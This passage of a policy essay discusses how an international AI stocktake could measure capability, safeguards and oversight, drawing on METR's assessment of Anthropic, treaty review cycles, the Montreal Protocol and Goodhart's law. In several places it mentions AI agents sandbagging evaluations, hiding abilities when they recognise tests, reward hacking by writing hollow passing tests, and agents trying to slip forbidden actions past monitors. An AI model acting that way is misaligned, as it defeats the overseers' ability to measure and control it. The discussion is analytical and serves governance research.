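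Tests of this kind can find weaknesses. In 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks examining OpenAI's internal monitoring and found vulnerabilities, according to a report that Bot Mutiny links to. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified this.

### METR's assessment of research acceleration

METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, until the end of October 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

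The main public evidence on the pace of AI progress is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

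Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but the internal models' scores do not. Assessors who saw only public models could therefore have missed a lasting change.

The same development can also look large or small depending on the indicator. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI must make researchers' work about ten times as fast to double overall progress, because progress also depends on computing power and new ideas get harder to find. A stocktake could therefore report that AI leads a quarter of the research, that progress has doubled, or that researchers work ten times as fast, and all three could be true at once. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain.

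Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might hold back further acceleration, which removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Partway through the assessment, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Wheatley reported that less than two months before the assessment came out, Anthropic had called on people to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows".

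An earlier disclosure shows how much a redaction can change readers' impressions. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the company had plausibly exceeded it.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when AI progress reaches twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to it, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has passed the twofold threshold. Anthropic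 told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

All of METR's estimates are above 1, so assessors could report with some confidence that Anthropic's progress had sped up. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether the speedup had passed a factor of 2. They also cover only one company, and nobody has published a comparable assessment of the others.

### What existing bodies supply

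Several international bodies already do part of a stocktake's work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews the evidence on capabilities, risks and safeguards. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and its writers had full control of the content. It does not make specific policy recommendations.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, and limited it to non-military uses of AI. According to its *Preliminary Report* (2026), the panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". According to the UN (2026), the panel warned in July 2026 that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. A few days after the warning, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a discussion forum with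 no national pledges to add up or review.

Under these mandates, experts can report that a danger is growing, but they can't tell governments which commitments to make. A stocktake is still possible, because the IPCC works under a similar rule and the parties to the Paris Agreement draw the political conclusions themselves. But governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes the findings harder for them to reject. Pouget and colleagues advised the UN to involve governments similarly, though they noted that a full IPCC report typically takes five to seven years. The UN chose an independent panel instead.

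In 2023, the G7 agreed a code of conduct for AI developers under the Hiroshima Process. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs the process's reporting framework, in which companies voluntarily answer the same questionnaire about how they identify risks, test models and protect them from theft. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, in 2025. The OECD publishes the answers but does not grade companies on them, so readers can compare the practices companies report but not how well companies carry them out.

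The largest gap is the lack of access to confidential data. Pouget and colleagues point out that the international report's first, interim edition relied on published sources and could not use companies' private data. With that restriction, assessors would miss the internal models that made the acceleration at Anthropic visible. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) outlines a plan that could fill part of the gap. METR would assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company and combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry. The plan would still depend on the companies' cooperation.

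Even with access to companies' data, assessors need to check how the companies interpret it. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found that the company's evidence was inadequate to show this. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

### How an overall score can mislead

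Once the data have been collected, governments and journalists will probably want a single score. The invented scores below, out of 100, show how much a single score would depend on the method used to calculate it.

| | 2027 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 90 | 50 |
| Oversight inside companies | 50 | 50 |
| Government capacity | 20 | 50 |
| **Ordinary average** | **53.3** | **50** |
| **Average with government capacity counted twice** | **45** | **50** |
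| **Geometric mean** | **44.8** | **50** |

The ordinary average shows a decline between 2027 and 2029. If assessors count government capacity twice, the score improves:

2027: (90 + 50 + 20 + 20) ÷ 4 = 45

2029: (50 + 50 + 50 + 50) ÷ 4 = 50

Keeping equal weights but using a geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, also reverses the ranking. For 2027 this is the cube root of 90 × 50 × 20, or 44.8. A geometric mean penalises uneven results, so strong safeguards make up for less of the weakness in government. The UN Development Programme switched to one for its Human Development Index in 2010 for a similar reason.

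A geometric mean seems better suited than an arithmetic mean to dangers that depend on the weakest link, and using only the lowest score may be better still. But the weight given to government capacity is a matter of judgement, and a government with no AI institute would have a reason to argue for a low weight.

Assessors also have to turn raw data into scores. Suppose a jailbreak time of 10 minutes scores 0 and 1,000 hours scores 100. On a linear scale, an improvement from 10 minutes to seven hours adds 0.7 points. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase counts equally, it adds 43. Either scale is defensible, so it would be better to publish the five groups separately and leave out the overall score.

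### Findings that need no end goal

Assessors could still report whether each indicator was rising or falling. They could say that capability at one leading developer was improving faster than a year earlier, and give the range of estimates. They could also compare this improvement with changes in safeguards and oversight.

Missing data would be a finding. A table showing which developers publish a detection rate for their monitors would show governments what to ask for next. If assessors marked each missing figure, companies would also find it harder to improve their apparent record by withholding bad results.

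A stocktake could most easily assess whether parties kept their promises. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a civil society tracker of the 16 companies that made safety commitments in Seoul. After the February 2025 deadline, six had fully met their commitments, four had partly met them, and six had fallen short. But a company that fell short of a more ambitious promise could still do more for safety than one that kept its promise to publish a safety framework by publishing a weak one.

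Governments could not determine from any of these findings how much more effort would be enough. If companies' monitors improved from catching 90 per cent of harmful actions to 95 per cent, the share they missed would halve, and assessors could rightly call this progress. To judge whether it was enough, they would also need to know how much harm each missed action might do and how many the world could tolerate.

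### Should safeguards advance as fast as capability?

A relative test would avoid part of this problem. Governments could agree that safeguards should advance at least as fast as capability between two stocktakes. They would not need to know the level of capability at which a catastrophe becomes likely, and they could pass by either improving safeguards or slowing development. The UN panel's warning is already a finding of this kind, though it doesn't put a number on the gap.

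Capabilities and safeguards are difficult to measure on one scale. Nobody can say how many points on a capability index would offset a jailbreak taking 40 times as long. Percentages don't help, because the index has no natural zero. A rise from 150 to 160 is a 7 per cent increase, but if Epoch AI had set all its scores 100 points lower, the same rise would be from 50 to 60, or 20 per cent.

Comparing each quantity's rate of improvement with its own earlier rate avoids the problem of an index's arbitrary zero. METR's figure of 1.9 is the ratio of points gained per year in two periods, so it doesn't depend on where the index starts. Assessors could ask whether safeguards were also improving 1.9 times as fast as before. But safeguards that had barely been improving could double their pace and still fall further behind.

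A better common scale might come from direct contests, as in Tegmark's oversight games. Testers could have the newest AI agents try to get forbidden actions past the newest monitors, then rate both sides as chess players are rated. If the monitor's rating is *g* points higher than the agent's, its expected success rate is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*g*/400))

A monitor that leads the agent by 100 points should succeed 64 per cent of the time. If both gain 200 points, the rate stays at 64 per cent. If the agent gains 200 and the monitor only 100, their scores are equal and the rate drops to 50 per cent.

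Contests of this kind can rate monitors and filters, which interact with the model directly, but not an incident-reporting law or a government's ability to respond to an emergency. The ratings would also be wrong if an agent deliberately performed below its ability during the test.

A constant success rate wouldn't keep the danger constant either. If monitors caught 64 per cent of harmful attempts, they would miss 360 of every 1,000. If companies ran ten times as many agents and attempts rose from 1,000 to 10,000, monitors would miss 3,600, but safeguards would still pass the relative test. The test also treats the gap in its first year as acceptable, so if safeguards were already too weak that year, governments could pass every later stocktake without ever making them strong enough.

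## Review cycles and the speed of capability change

Safeguards can fall further behind AI capability when reviews are further apart. The Paris negotiators chose a five-year review cycle for a quantity that changes slowly. AI capability changes so much in five years that an AI agreement would need a shorter cycle, or rules that can change between reviews.

### The stages of a climate review

| Stage | First global stocktake |
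|---|---|
| Data collection | Began November 2021 |
| Technical assessment | June 2022 to September 2023 |
| Political conclusion | December 2023 |
| New pledges | Due February 2025 |

The whole process took 39 months. Governments and experts held their last technical discussions in June 2023, so evidence had to arrive by about then to influence the pledges due 20 months later. Anything discovered just afterwards has to wait for the next pledges, due in early 2030, which is a delay of 80 months. In general,

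*delay = processing time + wait for the next review*

Processing takes 20 months and the wait ranges from 0 to 60 months, averaging 30, so the average delay is 50 months. Carbon dioxide concentration rises by only about 3 per cent in that time.

An AI stocktake on the same dates would have begun a year before ChatGPT was released and stopped taking evidence three months after GPT-4 was. By the time the new pledges were due, OpenAI had released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Epoch AI's capability index scores GPT-4 at 126 and o1 at 143. The best score is now 174, and governments would still be working under those pledges.

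### Current rates of change

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a software task that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The doubling time was 131 days (about four months) for models released since 2023 and 89 days (about three months) for those released since 2024.

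| Doubling time | Doublings in one year | Doublings in five years | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | 8.6 | 380-fold |
| 4 months | 3 | 15 | 33,000-fold |
| 3 months | 4 | 20 | 1,000,000-fold |

The table extrapolates the trends and is not a forecast. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 5 hours 20 minutes. Fifteen doublings would extend that to tasks that take one person about 87 working years, and nobody has such tasks to test a model on. METR already considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

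The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has also risen steeply, by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Five years at that rate would add 70 points, nearly twice the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, the leading model of June 2026. Recent scores are above the trend. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, 11.5 points above Fable 5's score five months earlier, which is a rate of about 28 points a year. Two releases are too few to establish a new trend, but the pace has changed before. Epoch AI found that the index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, so a review cycle that suits one period may be too slow for the next.

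Scores on a single test can change even faster. Frontier models scored under 1 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 when it launched in March 2026, although people could solve all its environments. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent using the standard one, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. The technical stage of the climate stocktake lasted almost twice as long as the time between the test's launch and these scores.

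### How reliable are these rates?

METR's doubling time changes little when analysts change the method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human task times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

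However, the same proportional increase in task length can add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Counting doublings therefore shows that capability is changing quickly, but not how much harder the newest tasks are.

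A more basic objection is that the tests overstate what the models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares test results with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. An extrapolation from test scores suggested that in September 2026 the leading models could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI's own estimate was about 12 minutes, 133 times lower. That estimate also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

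Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read METR's horizons as a measure of what AI can do in an ordinary job, but it is a weaker argument for a five-year review cycle. Even if real-world ability doubled only every two years, it would increase nearly sixfold in five. And some dangerous tasks, such as finding a software flaw, are closer to METR's well-specified tests than to office work.

### Annual and continuous reports

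The International AI Safety Report issued two shorter "key updates" in October and November 2025, between its January 2025 and February 2026 editions, because the field was changing too quickly for a yearly report to keep up. The October update attributed recent gains mainly to new training methods and to letting models reason for longer, rather than to larger models. This finding mattered to any government relying on a compute threshold, and waiting for the February edition would have delayed it by nearly four months.

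These updates provide evidence sooner, but no government has to respond to them. An annual stocktake that kept the climate timetable for everything else would have the same limitation. The average wait for a stocktake would fall from 30 months to 6, but processing would still take 20 months, so the average delay would be 26 months, or 6.5 doublings at four months each. If governments also cut processing to six months, the average delay would be a year, or three doublings.

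Continuous reporting has practical limits too. A single METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because staff run each task six times and check by hand for cheating. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page updated as results arrive, lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both released in April 2026, among the models without a time-horizon figure.

Replacing tests that models have mastered can also change the apparent trend. When METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. Progress since 2023 looked about 20 per cent faster on the larger set. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available to the public. An AI agreement could require developers to keep old models available to assessors for re-testing.

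### Reviews triggered by an event

Governments could instead start a review whenever something specific happens, such as a serious incident or a model reaching a set score. They would not have to wait for the next scheduled review, but responding would still take time. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed in November 2019 to add such agents to the list of chemicals they control most strictly, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. The parties to the nuclear safety convention held their special meeting 17 months after the Fukushima accident.

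A measured trigger can go off before any harm occurs, provided that governments set it low enough:

*trigger = limit − (rate of progress × time needed to respond) − measurement error*

Suppose governments want new rules in force before any model scores 200 on Epoch AI's index, and they need a year to agree and apply them. If scores rise 14 points a year and the error is 3 points, governments should start when a model reaches 200 − 14 − 3 = 183. If scores rise 28 points a year, they should start at 169, which the best public models have already reached. Capability also rises in jumps. Fable 5.2 raised the record by 5 points in one release, enough to use up several months of the margin.

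Anthropic's threshold of a twofold speed-up in research shows how hard it can be to tell whether a threshold has been met. Cotra explains that it applies whether Anthropic observes the speed-up or only expects it, so in principle the company can act early. But a company could dispute how large the speed-up is and whether AI caused it.

The estimates can also change while people are still discussing what to do. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at at least 1.5-fold six weeks before METR published its estimate of about twofold. Treaty negotiators would do better to define a trigger by a simple published measurement and leave the causes for the review to examine. An outside evaluator would have to take the measurement, since a developer that expected stricter rules would have a reason to delay it.

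### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best precedent for changing a treaty's limits quickly. It controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty through a procedure called adjustment, which works in five steps:

1. Expert panels review the science, environmental effects, technology and economics at least every four years.
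2. A party proposes a change based on such an assessment, and the secretariat sends it to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. At the meeting, the parties try to reach consensus.
4. If they fail, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote as a last resort.
5. The change binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notification.

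The voting rule protects large groups from being overruled. The original *Montreal Protocol* required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. UNEP records that in 1990 the parties replaced this requirement with separate majorities among developing countries and among all others. An AI agreement might require one majority among countries with frontier developers and another among countries without them.

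Governments used the procedure often in its first decade. In 1987 industrialised countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. In London in 1990 the parties adjusted this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They made further adjustments in 1995, 1997, 1999 and later. They have always reached consensus, though the possibility of a vote may have discouraged holdouts.

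The London adjustments took effect about eight months after the meeting, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Most of the adjustments made in Vienna in December 1995 also took effect about eight months later, on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Including the six months' notice required before a meeting, a proposal takes about 14 months to become a binding rule.

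Controlling new chemicals takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties adopted an amendment in London on the same day as the adjustments, and it took more than two years to enter into force. Under an AI treaty with the same rules, governments could lower a compute cap by adjustment, but they would need an amendment if they decided that compute was the wrong quantity to limit.

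A lower compute cap that took fourteen months to go from proposal to entry into force would be quick for a treaty but slow compared with AI progress. Algorithms would become 3.6 times as efficient in that time if their efficiency tripled each year, and about 15 times as efficient if it grew tenfold each year. Governments would have to set the cap for the algorithms they expected more than a year later, using estimates of efficiency gains that differ widely.

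The ozone negotiators also had advantages that a procedure can't supply. They could count each chemical in tonnes and weight it by how much ozone it destroys, and chemical companies were developing substitutes that they wanted to sell. The procedure let governments act quickly on good news about those substitutes.

### Technical bodies and automatic tightening

Governments can save more time by letting a standing body change technical limits without a full conference. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can revise the compute threshold as algorithms improve, and the revision takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within a few months. EU governments accept this because they already share courts and a parliament. The United States and China share neither, which helps explain why MIRI's draft treaty gives each of them a veto over its technical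 body.

The treaty could also schedule changes in advance. A compute cap could fall to a third of its previous level every year unless the parties agreed otherwise, which would offset a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. If the true gain were tenfold, the permitted effective compute would still grow 37-fold in three years, compared with 1,000-fold under a constant cap. If the true gain were only twofold, the permitted effective compute would shrink to 30 per cent of its original level over the same period, and developers could fairly complain that the rule was stricter than intended.

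The default determines who benefits from deadlock. With a constant cap, a government that wants to keep the limit effective has to persuade the others to lower it, while a falling cap shifts that burden to a government that wants more room. By contrast, under Finke's recommended five-year term, the whole agreement lapses if governments cannot agree to extend it. Automatic tightening therefore protects better against a stalled review, but governments may be less willing to sign a treaty that becomes stricter without their further consent.

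### Can reviews come too often?

Reviews can be too frequent for the evidence to show whether capabilities have changed. Epoch AI's 90 per cent uncertainty range for Fable 5's score is 6.4 points wide. At 14 points a year, the best score takes about five and a half months to rise by that much, so assessors who met every quarter could easily mistake noise for progress or miss a real change. At 28 points a year, it would take just under three months, and quarterly comparisons would start to make sense. Deeper investigations also take time. METR's study of Anthropic alone lasted 11 weeks.

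Diplomatic capacity also limits how often reviews can happen. About a third of the parties to the biodiversity convention had no national report ready for its latest global review. A small foreign ministry that struggles with one report every few years could not manage one every six months, and the countries with large AI companies would then dominate the results. A longer interval doesn't guarantee agreement, since parties to the nuclear review conferences have five years to prepare and often fail to agree.

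Supporters of faster reviews can answer that only the measures need to change quickly. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments kept the long-term aim of eliminating ozone-depleting chemicals but repeatedly changed the phase-out dates. UNEP likewise revises its emissions pathway while the temperature goal stays the same. An AI agreement could keep human control as its lasting goal and have a small technical group revise the tests and triggers every six months. Ministers could meet once a year or when a trigger is reached.

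This division of labour depends on experts being able to derive the measures from the goal. Ozone scientists could estimate how much each phase-out date would reduce the chlorine in the upper atmosphere. Nobody can calculate which score on a capability index is compatible with human control, so each revision of an AI trigger would be partly a new negotiation. More frequent reviews would then create more chances for deadlock, and the rule for what happens when negotiators fail to agree would matter more than the length of the cycle.

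## How a numeric target can distort what it governs

Even when governments revise a limit often, people can meet the number without reducing the danger. The economist Charles Goodhart described the underlying problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when officials use it to control something. A better-known version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

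Goodhart's law applies to most of the candidate targets for AI, because compute, capability and safety spending are only measurable proxies for risk.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four forms of the problem. In the *regressional* form, anyone who selects by an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. Suppose governments set a limit of 162 points on a capability index, and a developer trains ten versions of a model, each with a true score of 165. If the measurements have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, about the same as Epoch AI's, the lowest of ten results will average 161.9. The developer can release a version that passes, although it is as capable as the others and nobody has cheated. A regulator could catch this by testing the chosen version again.

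In the *extremal* form, the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. A wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limit. A capability test could fail similarly if models above a certain level recognised the test and hid their abilities. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says such failures are hard to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply, often with little warning.

In the *causal* form, trying to control the proxy breaks its link with the goal. Compute was a useful guide to capability while developers were free to buy more of it. Under a cap, they would put more effort into algorithms and inference, which the cap doesn't measure. Kaplan expects a loss limit to shift effort into reinforcement learning. Similarly, careful companies may spend more on safety, but a spending requirement would not necessarily make a careless company careful. *Cheap Reward Hacking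 Detection* (2026) describes a similar problem in software, where an AI agent told to add tests can write ones that pass without doing the work that makes the code correct.

In the *adversarial* form, someone with different aims exploits the measure. Officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. An AI developer could deliberately raise its model's loss or relabel other spending as safety research. AI models may also exploit a measure. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this possibility out of its experiments because the models were too weak to manipulate their scores. By 2026, METR's staff were checking test runs by hand for cheating.

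Optimizing hard for a proxy can be useless or harmful. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that which of these happens depends on how often the proxy is wrong by a very large amount. A test that gives every model a slightly wrong score may therefore be a safer target than one that is nearly always right but occasionally misses a catastrophic ability.

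### The case against a temperature goal

No government can fake the planet's temperature, so critics of the climate goal mostly object to how politicians and their advisers use it.

In a 2014 commentary in *Nature*, political scientist David Victor and astrophysicist Charles Kennel called on governments to drop the 2°C goal. *'Ditch the 2C warming goal'* (Monroe, 2014) summarises their argument. Governments can't directly control the average temperature, and because the goal sounds firm but concerns the future, it "has allowed politicians to pretend that they are organizing for action". It also let politicians neglect preparations for a hotter world. Surface temperatures had barely risen since 1998, although the oceans were still absorbing 93 per cent of the extra heat. Victor and Kennel wanted governments to track several vital signs, as doctors do, including ocean heat, Arctic temperatures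 and greenhouse gas concentrations.

Victor defended the proposal in The New York Times' *Getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (2014). He pointed out that central banks don't set interest rates by a single indicator. He also argued, based on the Millennium Development Goals, the UN's targets on poverty and health, that goals work best when their indicators respond to policy within a few years.

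In *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (2016), Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues join Jaeger and Jaeger in rejecting the idea that 2°C separates safe from dangerous warming. Many harms grow steadily worse without a single global threshold. The number of very hot days, for example, rises about sixfold with 1°C of warming and more than 20-fold with 2°C. They also ask whether people should accept a global average that leaves half the world living dangerously. They still consider temperature the best quantity for a climate target, and think the level matters less than it seems, because governments need to make very similar decisions now for either 1.5°C or 2°C.

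In *Climate advisers must maintain integrity* (2015), the German policy researcher Oliver Geden describes a distortion in the calculations that connect the temperature target to emissions. In 2007, the IPCC reported that emissions had to peak by 2015 to keep warming within 2°C. Its next assessment included pathways that stayed within that limit even though emissions were higher in 2030 than in 2014. Modellers achieved this by assuming that people would later remove huge amounts of CO2 from the air, mostly by growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon. This would have needed land one and a half times the size of India.

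An assumption about future carbon removal can move the deadline for zero emissions back six years without any actual cut or removal. The carbon budget left at the start of 2027 is 86.7 Gt, so emissions would have to fall in a straight line to zero in about four years, by 2030. If modellers assume that people will remove 130 Gt later in the century, the budget rises to 216.7 Gt and the decline can take ten years, until 2036.

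In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, McLaren and Markusson identify five successive kinds of climate target, from the 1992 goal of stabilising the climate to the Paris temperature limits. They find that each came with promises of future technology that made delay look acceptable, though this was not always deliberate. This history also weakens the case against temperature targets in particular, because governments put off action under the 1992 goal too, and it had no number.

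Other critics object to using one number at all. Morseletto, Biermann and Pattberg (2016), in *Governing by targets*, call this *reductio ad unum*, or reduction to one, and trace how 2°C developed from a science-driven idea into an adopted target. Christopher Shaw's book on the 2°C limit, which Geden reviewed in *Anchor Management* (Issues in Science and Technology), describes how a single limit makes danger seem the same for everyone and suggests that some warming is acceptable. People who take the limit for a scientific fact are also less likely to ask who chose it.

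### The case for keeping it

In *Limiting global warming to 2 °C*, the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf (2014) replied that governments need a number to judge their combined efforts against, and that temperature is the obvious choice because most climate risks depend on it. Temperature typically varies naturally by only about 0.1°C from year to year, whereas an index of extreme events, another of Victor and Kennel's suggestions, would be much noisier. Heat in the deep ocean is a poor guide to conditions on land. Rahmstorf did not object to extra limits, such as one on sea-level rise, as long as they did not replace the temperature goal.

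His best argument is that governments can keep a temperature limit when the science changes and revise only the emissions pathway. If they had agreed on a concentration of greenhouse gases instead, they might have had to renegotiate it whenever scientists revised their estimate of how much warming that concentration causes. But a flexible pathway also has a drawback, since Geden complains that modellers kept changing it to keep the goal feasible.

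Otto and Held, in *Targets in International Climate Policy*, think supporters and critics of the 2°C target were partly arguing about different things. A target can express a cautious decision about how much risk to accept, but it can also be a tool for getting governments to act, and critics mostly judged 2°C as a tool.

The evidence that the temperature target worked as a tool is mixed. Its clearest legal effect is the International Court of Justice's opinion on the 1.5°C goal. The COP Universities Alliance notes that the opinion was unanimous. It is only advisory, but the judges could hardly have been so specific if the goal had been just to avoid "dangerous interference". Britain's 2008 climate law, which required an 80 per cent cut in emissions by 2050, also drew on a global number. That number was a CO2 concentration, so the law is better evidence for numeric goals in general than for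 temperature goals.

Projected warming has fallen too. Geden wrote in 2017 that the pledges made around the Paris conference would probably lead to 3 to 3.5°C by 2100. In the *Secretary-General's video message for the 2025 Emissions Gap Report*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres put warming under that year's pledges at 2.3°C, down from 2.6°C a year earlier. UNEP's 2026 estimate is back up to about 2.6°C. Cheap solar and wind power account for an unknown part of the fall since Paris.

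### After the limit fails

On 22 October 2025, Guterres said that overshooting 1.5°C "is now inevitable", according to The Express Tribune's *Overshooting 1.5C climate target 'inevitable'* (2025). Two weeks later, he still supported the goal, saying in *This COP must ignite a decade of acceleration and delivery* (Guterres, 2025) that governments should keep the overshoot small and short, and bring warming back below 1.5°C before the end of the century.

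The geographer Mike Hulme told Grist that the 1.5°C goal had been almost impossible from the start. He worries that people who were taught to see it as a cliff edge will now conclude that it is too late and become cynical. Throp and Laybourn (2023), in *Global warming*, would instead target specific threats, such as simultaneous crop failures in several of the world's main growing regions, because some of these could happen even below 1.5°C.

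Joeri Rogelj, one of Knutti's co-authors, took the opposite view in a 2024 commentary for Project Syndicate. He argued that the risks and governments' treaty duties remain after a safety limit is exceeded, and that the goal still requires governments to limit the excess and then reverse it. In 2026 he and others argued in *Nature* that keeping 1.5°C as the reference point lets researchers work out which earlier cuts were feasible and who failed to make them, and that a new, looser goal would make that failure easier to forget. IIASA's *Climate enters overshoot era and science and policy need to react* summarises their argument.

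Another *Nature* commentary of 2026 proposed replacing temperature limits with clean-energy targets. Its measure, the clean-energy shift, is

*growth rate of clean energy − growth rate of total energy demand*

Lynas (2026) reports in *FAQ on 'Clean Energy Shift'* that the recent value of the Clean Energy Shift is about 4 per cent and would have to rise substantially to eliminate fossil fuels by 2050. Governments can influence this number directly and see the result each year, as Victor and Kennel wanted.

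The new measure can also mislead. Suppose the world uses 1,000 units of energy, of which 100 are clean. If total demand grows by 3 per cent and clean energy by 6 per cent, the shift looks healthy at 3 per cent, but fossil energy rises from 900 units to 924. If 500 units were clean at the start, the same shift would keep fossil energy at 500. The rule that AI safeguards should keep pace with capability is also sensitive to the starting point. Despite the commentary's title, Lynas now describes the measure as a complement to temperature goals.

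### Would an AI limit license development up to the limit?

Shaw's concern about an acceptable amount of warming also applies to AI. If governments set a capability limit of 180 points, investors could press a developer that might have stopped at 170 to use the remaining ten. OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay in late 2026 show that companies sometimes hold back without a limit, so setting one could weaken restraint that already exists. Most of the better-informed groups in the Australian game likewise settled for the midpoint of the range instead of the safe amount.

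The climate record gives less support to the claim that a numeric limit becomes a quota to use up. Governments are going past 1.5°C, partly because they expect to remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere later. An AI limit would encourage the same behaviour if developers could count safeguards they planned to build. A company might train a model beyond the limit this year because it expected to have a better monitor next year. Inspectors should therefore count only safeguards that developers have already built and tested.

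Another remedy is the British nuclear rule that operators must keep reducing risk even when it is already below the legal maximum. Adding such a duty to an AI risk limit would give developers much less excuse to go right up to the limit.

### Is a wrong number worse than none?

The ozone treaty is good evidence that governments can correct a numeric target, because they soon replaced its original CFC limit with a much stricter one. But they don't always do so. They kept the 0.7 per cent aid target after the calculation behind it no longer supported it.

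Knutti's point about similar first steps applies only partly to AI. Companies would need to protect model weights and accept outside testing under almost any limit. But a hundredfold error in a compute cap would matter from the first day. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop new frontier training, while one of 10²⁶ would have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026.

A wrong numeric target does most harm when it replaces a better safeguard. In an invented example, a dangerous ability appears somewhere between 180 and 220 points, with every level equally likely, and developers will go past 220 unless someone stops them. A limit of 200 then fails half the time, while expert review of each model fails 40 per cent of the time. If governments replace the review with the limit, the chance of failure rises from 40 to 50 per cent. If they use both and the failures are independent, it drops to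 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 per cent. A poor limit can therefore still reduce risk if governments keep the review.

Choosing the wrong quantity to limit is worse than choosing the wrong level, because governments can correct a level by changing the number, for example from 200 to 190. If a loss limit pushed developers into riskier training, as Kaplan fears, lowering the limit would push them further.

### Does the lack of a number favour whoever moves fastest?

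Without an agreed limit, anyone who wants a developer to stop has to argue the case for each new model, and the developer can continue in the meantime. OpenAI said its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, which is direct evidence that a company falls behind by slowing down alone. Similarly, the nuclear-armed states have a duty to disarm but no timetable, and they have kept their arsenals for decades.

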